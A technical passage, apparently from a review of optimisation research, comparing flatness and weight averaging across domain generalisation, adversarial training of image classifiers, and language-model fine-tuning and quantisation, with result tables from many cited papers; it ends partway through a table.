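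Diversity and flatness partly overlap as explanations. If each network's prediction changes linearly with small changes in its weights, averaging lowers the squared error by the mean of (fₘ − f̄)², where fₘ is one network's prediction and f̄ is the average prediction. This equals the mean of ½dᵀHd, the gain from averaging in a quadratic valley. H is now the Hessian of the loss on the new domain, and d is a network's displacement from the average. For a given spread of weights, averaging therefore helps most where the loss curves steeply along the directions in which the networks differ.

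SAM may flatten some of those directions, which would improve each network but leave less disagreement between networks for averaging to cancel. Consistent with this, Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints from a SAM run were much less diverse than those from an ordinary run.

### Experiments with more diverse networks

To test their account, Ramé and colleagues measured the diversity of two networks by dividing the number of different errors by the number of simultaneous errors, which are images that both networks got wrong. A higher ratio means the networks are less likely to fail on the same images.

 

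The gain from averaging rose with diversity, and rose faster when Ramé and colleagues averaged more networks. Part of this correlation is expected, because averaging can cancel more errors when networks misclassify different images. Comparing networks from separate runs with checkpoints from one run is more informative. The networks from separate runs were more diverse. When Ramé and colleagues averaged up to 60 sets of weights from each source, the two averages performed equally well at first, but the one from separate runs gradually became better as they added more weights.

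Diversity among the networks helped only while their weights remained close enough to average. When the networks were trained with extreme settings, or when their final layers started from different random weights, the averaged network could perform worse than the individual networks.

Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) fine-tunes one pretrained network many times with moderately different settings and averages the resulting weights. The table gives mean accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets. In the last column, every run starts from a final layer that was trained first, with the rest of the network frozen.

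| Method | Random final layer | Pretrained final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Average along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 networks' predictions | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The best result is 1.1 points above SWAD, but part of that lead comes from the better starting point. Averaging along a single run gave gains of 2.0 and 1.5 points, and using 20 separate runs added only 0.2 and 0.5. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, 20 runs with a random final layer did worse than one averaged run (48.9% against 49.9%) because some of the runs were poor. Extra diversity therefore helps, but its benchmark gains are modest.

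### Large learning rates and flatness-aware training

*Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) argues in favour of flat minima, using an optimiser called Lookahead. Lookahead takes 15 steps at ten times the usual learning rate, moves the main weights 5% of the way towards where those steps ended, and repeats. The paper compares the top Hessian eigenvalue and DomainBed accuracy of networks trained with Lookahead against those of networks trained with other methods.

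| Method | Top eigenvalue | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 188 | 63.3% |
| SWAD | 106 | 66.9% |
| Lookahead | 51 | 67.1% |
| SAM | 38 | 64.5% |

All three alternatives produce flatter and more accurate networks than ordinary training, but SAM produces the flattest networks and improves accuracy the least. Zhang, Qi and colleagues accept that a low top eigenvalue may not be the only explanation for good performance on new domains.

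Lookahead's large learning rate increases both flatness and diversity, so the method doesn't separate their effects. After 15 steps at the usual rate, the network's features on an unseen domain had a similarity of 0.98 to those it started with, compared with 0.59 at the higher rate. Flatness was also not enough by itself. Using the higher rate without moving back towards the main weights gave a flatter network but cut accuracy on PACS from 83.0% to 75.4%, because training failed to converge.

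SAM's ranking depends on the measure of flatness. It is much flatter than SWAD by top eigenvalue, but Cha and colleagues found SWAD flatter by the average rise in loss over a finite distance. Ramé and colleagues found similar Hessian traces for SAM and weight averaging. Since the trace is also an average measure, this gives little support to the argument one could make from Cha and colleagues' result, that average flatness is what matters on new domains.

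*Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers a stronger defence of flatness. Its optimiser, FAD, penalises both the largest rise in loss near the current weights and the steepest slope there. On PACS, FAD reached a lower top Hessian eigenvalue and trace than SAM, SGD or Adam. Its accuracy on unseen domains averaged 67.6% across six datasets, against 66.4% for SAM and 65.6% for Adam.

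FAD also improved weight averaging, which SAM had failed to do. SWAD's average accuracy over the five usual datasets was 65.3% with Adam and 66.5% with FAD, so flatness-aware training and averaging can work together. But both results were below the original SWAD result of 66.9%, by 1.6 points with Adam and 0.4 with FAD.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain FAD's advantage. Each FAD step took about three times as long as an Adam step, but FAD averaged 78.7% accuracy on four datasets after 5,000 steps, while Adam reached 77.3% after 15,000. FAD's error bound includes a term for the difference between training and test domains, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training can't reduce that term.

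Other work also finds benefits from SAM. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) compares eight versions of SAM and reports that the best ones improve on the original. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024), SAM beat SGD on all four domains of VLCS, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. That paper attributes the improvement to better features, so SAM's gains may not come from flatness.

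### Flatness and agreement between domains

*DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes flatness from agreement between the training domains, showing that the total loss can be flat where the loss on each domain is steep. Suppose two domains have losses |x − 1| and |x + 1|. Their average is 1 everywhere between x = −1 and x = 1, but moving from x = 0 to x = 0.1 lowers the first loss by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. A new domain that resembles only one of them would not benefit from the flatness of the average.

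In plots for a network trained on PACS, SAM flattened the total loss but left the losses on individual domains sharp. DGSAM perturbs the weights using each domain's gradient in turn, which made the individual losses flatter too. Song, Lee and colleagues also report better accuracy on DomainBed.

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, express the trade-off in a formula. If training and test domains are random draws from the same wider collection, the expected excess loss on a new domain is approximately

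(1/2K)·tr(H⁻¹Σ) + ½σ²·tr(H).

K is the number of training domains, H is the average Hessian, Σ is the covariance of the gradients across domains, and σ is the size of any random noise in the weights. The first term is smaller when the domains' gradients agree, but it grows as curvature falls, because the same disagreement between domains moves a flat minimum further. The second term is smaller at flat minima.

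For a model with one weight and a loss of curvature h, the two terms might be 0.04/h and 0.01h. Their total is 0.085 at h = 0.5, 0.04 at h = 2 and 0.05 at h = 4, so the flattest minimum does not have the lowest total. Ballas and Diou also use quadratic losses to prove that either term can be tiny while the other is arbitrarily large.

SAGE combines a variant of SAM with random noise that increases when the domains' gradients disagree. Starting from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, it averaged 78.9% accuracy on DomainBed, compared with 76.2% for SAM and 75.5% for ordinary training. On OfficeHome, removing the noise lowered accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.8%. The SAGE paper describes the link between its theorem and the method as motivation, not proof. The starting model made a much larger difference than any of these methods. Ordinary training scored 12 points higher from CLIP than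 it did from the ImageNet network in the original benchmark.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments vary flatness and agreement between domains, but not the diversity of the averaged networks. To separate the effects of flatness and diversity, one could average sets of networks that disagree equally often on the new domain but differ in curvature, then average sets that have the same curvature but disagree at different rates. The individual networks would need to be equally accurate in every set, since SAM and large learning rates change accuracy.

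## Robustness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example can look identical to the original image, yet the network mislabels it. To make one, an attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written as ε = 8/255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps and brings the image back within this limit after each one. AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks, is the usual final test.

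Ordinary training gives almost no protection. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, attacked an ordinarily trained 18-layer network with 100 steps of PGD, and its accuracy fell to 2.3%. The most reliable defence is adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the attacked images. It looks for weights w that minimise the adversarial loss, which is the average over images x with labels y of

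max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y),

where δ is the change to the pixels.

A flat minimum of the ordinary loss does not directly protect a network against changes to the pixels. But the adversarial loss is also a function of the weights, so the shifted-loss argument can apply to it. At a flat minimum of the adversarial loss, resistance to attack should carry over better from training images to new ones.

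### Robust overfitting

Robustness on training images often carries over poorly to test images. Partway through adversarial training, accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues drew attention to it in 2020. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that accuracy on unattacked test images continues to improve during this decline. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting is worse when the attacker may change the pixels more, and fairly mild at ε = 2/255.

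The baseline network of Stutz and colleagues, a typical case, began to overfit shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 60 of 150. Its error rate under attack on test images rose from 54.6% at the best checkpoint to 62.8% at the end of training, when its error rate on training images was 10.7%. The adversarial loss on test images ended at 3.91. Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so the network was often confidently wrong. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best under attack on held-out images.

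### Measuring flatness under attack

Stutz and colleagues trained dozens of versions of an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, using seven steps of PGD per batch. They compared optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes, activation functions, data augmentation and several specialised forms of adversarial training.

They measured flatness with the layer-scaled weight changes described in the discussion of rescaling. The average-case measure used ten random changes of up to half the length of each layer's weights, and the worst-case measure used the most damaging change of well under 1% of that length. They attacked the images again after changing the weights, because an attack designed for the old weights would understate the loss. The table gives the rise in adversarial loss by each measure, so lower numbers mean flatter minima. The error rates are for AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

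| Training method | Error, best checkpoint | Error, final | Final adversarial loss | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (SGD) | 54.6% | 62.8% | 3.91 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 53.0% | 60.0% | 3.84 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Strong weight decay | 54.8% | 58.1% | 1.65 | 0.50 | 3.93 |
| Adam | 57.5% | 57.5% | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | 54.0% | 61.2% | 2.12 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
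| Adversarial weight perturbation | 53.6% | 54.3% | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 1.18 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Adversarial weight perturbation is close to SAM applied to the adversarial loss.

Across all their networks, the adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case rise and 0.54 with the worst-case rise. Its correlation with the average-case rise in the ordinary loss was only 0.27, so flatness measured on unattacked images is a poor guide to resistance to attack. For example, clipping every weight to a small range made the ordinary loss over three times sharper than the baseline's (0.74 against 0.21) but the adversarial loss about three times flatter (0.41 against 1.21).

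### Weight averaging, weight decay and Adam

Weight averaging lowered the final error by 2.8 points without making the network measurably flatter. The average-case rise was slightly higher than the baseline's, and the worst-case rise was lower by much less than the difference between two baseline training runs. The drop in error is uncertain, because an error rate near 60% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and three other averaging windows gave final errors between 61.0% and 62.3%.

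Weight averaging should have a small effect at the end of training. The running average covered roughly the last epoch, and by then the learning rate was a thousandth of its starting value, so there was little noise left to cancel.

Weight decay had a clearer effect on flatness. Raising its strength from zero to 0.05 lowered the average-case rise from 2.53 to 0.50 and the final error from 65.7% to 58.1%. The measure adjusts for the size of each layer's weights, so shrinking the weights can't explain the change. However, the four non-zero settings had almost the same error at their best checkpoints, between 54.3% and 55.3%, so stronger weight decay mostly reduced later overfitting.

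Plots of the adversarial loss along random directions can be misleading about flatness. In these plots, Adam's minimum looked less flat than the SGD baseline's, but it was flatter by both numerical measures. Adam's advantage in robustness is also misleading, because its network still had an error rate of 52.3% on attacked training images and so had hardly fitted them, let alone overfitted. With early stopping, the SGD baseline was 2.9 points better.

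### The top eigenvalue

Stutz and colleagues report that the top eigenvalue rose as a single network overfitted but did not correlate with robustness across networks. The lack of correlation is unsurprising, since rescaling alone changed one network's eigenvalue from 505 to 7936. They also computed the eigenvalue from the ordinary loss, not the adversarial one. Among the unscaled networks, one trained with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find wide valleys, had the highest eigenvalue, 5773. It had a lower error than the baseline, whose eigenvalue was 1990.

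The published figures for nine networks, excluding the rescaled copies, are more mixed. The average-case rise has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the adversarial loss, compared with 0.35 for the top eigenvalue. Their correlations with the error rate are 0.50 and 0.58 respectively, and with only nine networks either could be due to chance. So the average-case rise, the better flatness measure, predicts the adversarial loss much more clearly than the error rate.

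Confidence may explain the difference. Label smoothing trains a network to give less extreme probabilities. It almost halved both the adversarial loss and the average-case rise in loss, but lowered the error by only 1.6 points. A less confident network has a lower loss when it is wrong, and its loss may also change less when the weights move, even if it makes nearly the same mistakes.

### How much of the correlation comes from overfitting

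Much of the link between flatness and robustness seems to reflect how far each network had overfitted by the end of training. Stutz and colleagues sorted their main networks into three groups by final error:

| Group | Average-case rise | Final error | Error at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.40 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Average | 0.69 | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Poor | 1.21 | 61.0% | 54.4% |

The sharpest group had the highest final error, but at its best it had been more robust than the middle group.

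Stutz and colleagues also measured eight published networks whose developers had stopped training early. As a group, these were flatter and more robust than the networks they had trained themselves. Within the group, though, the flatter networks tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 between the average-case rise and the adversarial loss. The most robust network, with an error of 40.8%, was the sharpest (0.70), while the flattest (0.08) had an error of 45.8%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in architecture and training data. Still, flatness looks more useful for detecting robust overfitting than for choosing between networks that have avoided it.

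### What weight averaging adds

Researchers began using weight averaging in adversarial training in 2020. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) aimed for the benefits of an ensemble without the heavy computation of training several networks adversarially. A month later, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested an exponential moving average of the weights on a 28-layer network. Averaging raised accuracy under attack by 1.41 percentage points from a baseline of 50.8%, or by 0.73 points when the network also trained on 500,000 extra images.

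The baseline varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so the larger gain is well beyond run-to-run variation. Gowal and colleagues had already used early stopping, so averaging must have improved the best checkpoint as well as slowing the decline after it. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, which makes it easier to stop training at a good time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, reported a reduction in robust overfitting on five image datasets. But they combined SWA with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another network's softer predictions, so their results don't isolate the effect of averaging.

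Later work suggests that averaging does not prevent robust overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* found that averaged networks still overfit, whereas adding 500,000 images eliminated the overfitting. *MEAT* (2024) reports that averaging raises peak accuracy under attack, but that accuracy then falls as fast as it does without averaging. This happens because the average also overfits once every set of weights in the averaging window has overfitted.

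*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that weight averaging helps more when something else reduces overfitting, because there are then more good checkpoints to average. Gowal and colleagues' results don't fit this well, since extra images halved the gain from averaging.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists benchmark results with larger gains from averaging, for 18-layer networks with multi-step adversarial training. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 17.0% to 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The gain on CIFAR-10 is over four times what Gowal and colleagues found, and the learning-rate schedule may explain the difference. If overfitting sets in as the learning rate falls, the best single checkpoint comes from a stage when the weights are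 still noisy, and averaging can remove that noise without the overfitting.

A related method in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) left a minimal gap between the best and final checkpoints. It beat four other adversarial training methods by 0.4 to 2.2 points on three datasets. These results are better evidence that combining weights can limit overfitting, but none of the four methods was plain weight averaging.

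### A flat path to a network with no robustness

Single-step attacks make adversarial training much faster but introduce a different failure, called catastrophic overfitting. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The training loss did not reveal the failure because the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training.

Pan saved the weights and their EMA every 100 batches during another such collapse. In the 100 batches around the collapse, the current weights went from 44% to 11% accuracy under the ten-step attack, while their accuracy on unattacked images rose from 73% to 80%. The EMA stayed at 44% to 46% throughout. (Pan had to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics first, as SWA does, because with the old statistics it did no better than chance.)

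Pan then moved in a straight line from the EMA weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by about 70% of its starting value. A flat training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is robust. The path was flat because the training loss measured performance only against an attack that the collapsed network could still resist.

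Here too, averaging mostly delays collapse. In 11 benchmark runs that collapsed, the EMA collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four and lasted until the end of training in seven. Pan used this delay to rescue training by resetting the weights to their EMA whenever accuracy under attack on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without resets. None collapsed with resets, and their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. A short delay can make a reset fail. In one run, a reset at the first sign of trouble led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, but a reset one epoch later led to 7.9%, because the collapsing weights had already changed the average too much. Resets also failed with the simplest form of single-step training, where the average drifted along with the weights.

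### Muon in adversarial training

Yan and colleagues compared SGD, AdamW and Muon in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and also tested SAM on two networks. They trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers for 100 epochs each, using ten-step attacks. They tried three ways of limiting the change to the pixels, plus a mixture of two of them. The table shows accuracy under attack for the usual limit of 8/255, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training.

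| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8%, 41.7% | 39.6%, 38.6% | 43.9%, 43.7% | not tested |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1%, 37.2% | 42.5%, 41.4% | 46.7%, 43.8% | 46.1%, 46.2% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1%, 39.2% | 42.6%, 40.9% | 46.6%, 46.8% | not tested |
| ViT-B | 31.0%, 26.2% | 12.1%, 12.9% | 30.4%, 19.9% | 28.1%, 28.5% |
| ViT-L | 34.3%, 25.6% | 12.9%, 6.1% | 31.8%, 23.0% | not tested |

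At the best checkpoint, Muon beat AdamW on every network, and AdamW was close to chance on the transformers. Muon beat SGD only on the two wide convolutional networks.

The SGD results on those two networks look too weak to show that Muon is better. SGD did worse as the networks grew, which is unusual. Gowal and colleagues had reached 52.9% with SGD on WideResNet-34-20, almost 12 points more than Yan and colleagues got with SGD and 6 points more than they got with Muon. Gowal and colleagues started from a learning rate of 0.1, whereas Yan and colleagues list 1.0 for convolutional networks, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for Muon's lead.

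Muon does not prevent robust overfitting either. A ViT-B trained with it lost over 10 points of robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints. The worst case was a WideResNet-34-20 trained on the mixture of attacks. The share of images it classified correctly under both attacks fell from 39.2% to 11.1%, almost entirely because it lost its resistance to one of them.

With SAM, both networks kept their accuracy to the end of training. They also kept it when trained on the mixture of attacks, where the largest drop was 0.1 points. This is some of the better evidence that seeking flatness helps against robust overfitting, though it seems to come from one run per setting. SAM's extra computation also matters less here, because the ten attack steps already take up most of the training time. In the one comparison of training times, SAM took 12% longer than Muon.

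In a smaller test on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, the best checkpoints reached 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. By the end of training, all three were below 10%.

Yan and colleagues measured the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch its input, rather than the sharpness of the loss. Their measurements concern sensitivity to inputs, because multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on how strongly a small change to the pixels can affect the output.

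Muon's steps and weight decay together limit the spectral norm. Each step adds at most about η, the learning rate, and weight decay of strength λ removes a fraction ηλ of the norm. These balance when the norm is 1/λ, which is 2,000 for the λ of 0.0005 used here, or about 2,200 after allowing for Muon's approximations. The measured norms were between about 1 and 55, so the limit had no practical effect, and SGD often had smaller norms than Muon. These measurements therefore do not explain Muon's results, and whether Muon reaches flatter minima of the adversarial loss is still untested.

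## Language models after quantisation and fine-tuning

Developers rarely release a language model exactly as pretraining leaves it. They fine-tune it on instructions or a specialised subject, and often quantise it so that it takes up less memory. Both steps move the weights, so flatness matters directly: the loss on the original task rises by about half the squared distance moved, times the curvature in that direction. (Pretraining stops short of an exact minimum, but the remaining slope is usually small.)

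### How quantisation moves the weights

Quantisation methods usually handle weights in groups, typically of 128. With 4 bits, the simplest method places 16 evenly spaced levels across a group's range and rounds each weight to the nearest level. If the weights run from −0.15 to 0.15, the levels are 0.02 apart and no weight moves by more than 0.01. With 2 bits, there are only four levels, 0.1 apart.

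If the quantisation levels are a distance s apart, the mean squared rounding error is about s²/12. If the errors are independent, the expected rise in loss is then s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes s five times larger and the predicted rise 25 times larger, although the quadratic approximation to the loss may not hold for errors that large.

Doubling the weights doubles s, and in a layer followed by normalisation it also cuts the curvature to a quarter, so the two effects cancel. A low top eigenvalue that comes from large weights therefore does not protect the model against rounding. This may help explain why a model in *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) collapsed at 4 bits despite a top eigenvalue near zero.

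Real rounding errors are not independent. GPTQ, the method in many of the experiments below, rounds some of a layer's weights and then adjusts the rest to offset the error in the layer's output. Errors can also cancel between layers. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found that the error a layer adds tends to oppose the error already in its input. Errors build up much faster in models with random weights. The trace can't reflect this cancellation because it leaves out the Hessian's off-diagonal entries.

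### Flatter pretraining in small models

Watts and colleagues compared AdamW with SAM for pretraining language models with 20 million to 150 million weights. They also varied AdamW's peak learning rate and the length of the learning-rate decay at the end of training. They then fine-tuned the models at many learning rates on five datasets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music.

They measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning. Since a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, they compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data. Their main result is for a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Its pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM helped least when the fine-tuning data was instructions, probably because that dataset is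 closest to the pretraining text.

SAM's models often had a slightly higher pretraining loss, so they might have forgotten less only because they were less fully trained. But SAM also did better when Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss.

Changing the learning rate also reduced forgetting, without SAM's extra computation. Higher peak rates reduced it even when they made the pretraining loss worse. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the least forgetting. Both results are consistent with the stability limit.

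The same changes helped with 4-bit quantisation. SAM reduced the rise in loss from 0.14 to 0.08 for models trained on 24 billion tokens, and by a factor of two to three at the largest token budgets. SAM also helped when Watts and colleagues added random noise in proportion to the size of each layer's weights. Because the noise was scaled this way, SAM's advantage is unlikely to come merely from larger weights.

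With AdamW, models became more fragile as they trained on more tokens, a pattern that Springer and colleagues had reported in 2025 and named catastrophic overtraining. In these experiments, part of the increase in fragility may come from the learning rate. Watts and colleagues chose the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss at each budget, so the peak rate for the 60-million-weight models was 0.001 at 12 billion tokens and 0.0003 at 192 billion. The comparison with SAM avoids this problem because both optimisers used the same rates.

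### Results at a billion weights

SAM roughly doubles the computation in each step, which adds up to a lot over a whole pretraining run. Watts and colleagues therefore tried using it only while the learning rate decayed, over the last 10% of training. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the total computation.

They then tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate, using either AdamW or SAM. The SAM version started slightly weaker, averaging 42.9 on ten benchmarks against 43.2 for the AdamW version. But after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, its average fell 31% less than the AdamW version's. It fell 22% less after fine-tuning on StackMathQA, another mathematics dataset, and 35% less after fine-tuning on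 Tülu-3, a set of instructions.

Watts and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the fourth dataset, MusicPile. In the results, they describe the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, but in the conclusion they write that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. They give percentages only for the other three, which suggests that the conclusion is right. If so, the failure would be notable, because MusicPile was among the datasets where SAM helped the small models most.

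After 4-bit quantisation, the SAM model lost 40% less of its benchmark average. Most of that advantage came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| | AdamW | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks, original | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| Average of ten benchmarks, 4-bit | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K, original | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K, 4-bit | 21.6 | 35.2 |

GSM8K accounts for about 80% of the gap between the two quantised models. On the other nine benchmarks, the SAM model lost an average of 1.9 points, only 17% less than the AdamW model's 2.3, with both losses measured from the AdamW model's original score. SAM may protect multi-step calculation in particular, but GSM8K could also be an outlier, since each optimiser appears to have had only one training run.

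### Curvature along the fine-tuning direction

To test whether curvature explains these gains, Watts and colleagues computed the curvature along the change in weights from fine-tuning the 60-million-weight models on code. They then compared the predicted loss with the actual loss.

The quadratic formula usually predicted too much forgetting. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but overestimated the loss more as the learning rate or the number of pretraining tokens increased. Lowering the curvature therefore lowers a rough upper limit on forgetting, but does not determine how much forgetting occurs.

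Models trained with SAM had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction at every token budget, and raising AdamW's peak learning rate also lowered it. This is better evidence than the top eigenvalue, because the direction of highest curvature may have little to do with fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning moves each model in its own direction, so the measurement depends on the fine-tuning run as well as the model. Watts and colleagues attribute the gains to lower curvature rather than smaller weight changes, but their curvature figures are per unit of squared distance, so those figures alone can't rule out that the SAM models' weights also changed less.

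### Learning-rate decay before fine-tuning

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) explain why sharpness and the fine-tuning learning rate should have similar effects. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each. At the same fine-tuning loss, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates lost more of their general abilities, and their internal features changed more.

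In a simple version of their argument, a step of size α lowers the fine-tuning loss by α − ½hα², where h is the curvature, and changes the features in proportion to α. The change in features per unit of loss removed is then proportional to 1/(1 − ½hα). With h = 1, this is 1.1 for a step of 0.2 and 2 for a step of 1. Only the product hα matters, so doubling the curvature does as much harm as doubling the learning rate. In one of their models, Rofin and colleagues found that, as expected, the features changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved along each of the first 100 updates, while the improvement in loss tailed off. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

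The most telling evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues estimated its sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed level until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply, and forgetting jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues accept that their evidence linking learning-rate decay to sharpness is correlational.

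In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared models pretrained with and without learning rate decay. Without decay, a model with 8 billion weights had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than the best decayed model's, and its benchmark average was 0.8 points lower. After fine-tuning, it was 1.1 points ahead. The lead was 0.3 points for a model with 1 billion weights, but grew to 0.7 when pretraining used 2 trillion tokens. Yano and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the decayed models' lower scores.

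The decayed models had a Hessian trace two to three times higher than the undecayed models. Across the schedules tested at 1 billion weights, the trace had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning, but with only seven schedules, this could be chance. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate may also replace the missing decay by removing the noise that a constant rate leaves. That would explain how the undecayed model could match the decayed one after fine-tuning, but it doesn't obviously explain why it scores higher.

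These experiments did not include weight averaging. A related method averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that this did not reduce forgetting, possibly because the two sets of weights were too far apart. If the loss were quadratic around the original weights, moving halfway back to them would have cut forgetting to a quarter.

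### Learning-rate decay before quantisation

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that models become harder to quantise during training mostly because the learning rate decays. Earlier researchers had concluded that the difficulty grows with the amount of training data. The 2025 team quantised hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion weights and measured the percentage by which quantisation raised the loss. For SmolLM3, this percentage rose early in training, stayed fairly level over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and then spiked when the learning rate fell.

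Their own experiments separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of training data. They trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate. At several points, up to 100 billion tokens, they branched off runs with a short learning rate decay. The branches ended with similar quantisation errors despite large differences in the amount of training data. A higher peak learning rate reduced the error, even when the models had similar loss before quantisation.

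Plots of the loss around these models help to separate the effect of how far quantisation moves the weights from the effect of curvature. In models trained with a lower peak learning rate, 4-bit quantisation moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more. Smaller weights would make the quantisation levels finer and the curvature higher, but those two effects should roughly cancel, so weight size alone can't easily explain the larger rise in loss.

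Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also measured the Hessian during training. When the learning rate fell, its top eigenvalue and trace rose abruptly, and the trace closely followed the quantisation error. The gradient also grows at this stage, so they tried a variant of AdamW that suppresses this growth. The quantisation error hardly changed, which is evidence against gradient growth as the cause.

### Averaging before quantisation

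If learning-rate decay makes a model fragile under quantisation, weight averaging could replace it, since averaging removes much of the same noise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues applied LAWA to the 160-million-weight model, averaging five checkpoints saved 500 steps apart at a constant learning rate. The averaged model performed better than a single checkpoint but worse than the decayed branches before quantisation, and matched or beat those branches after 3-bit quantisation.

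Three larger OLMo-2 models are each an average of several separate runs that finished training on different data, and each average also had a lower quantisation error than any of its components. The released SmolLM3 combines 90% of one checkpoint with 10% of an earlier one, and quantisation degraded it less than it degraded either checkpoint.

The gains can be much smaller. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes a test on a model with 500 million weights. Averaging the last few checkpoints cut the loss from quantisation by up to 10% with simple rounding but at most 2% with GPTQ. Averaging had no discernible effect when the model was also trained to compensate for quantisation, so the developers left it out of their final recipe. Their checkpoints came from the decay phase, when there is less noise to cancel and the curvature may already have risen.

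### Lag and noise

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, offer a theory of how much to average. They split each checkpoint into the mean weights that many repeated runs would reach by that step and the particular run's random deviation from that mean. As in the analysis by Ousherovitch and Wang, more averaging reduces the noise but makes the averaged weights lag further behind the current mean.

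If w_d is the share given to the checkpoint d places before the last, then

lag = Σ d·w_d and noise = Σ w_d².

Lag is the average age of the checkpoints. Noise is the fraction of one checkpoint's random variance that survives, provided the deviations are independent. For ten checkpoints:

| Shares | Lag | Noise |
|---|---|---|
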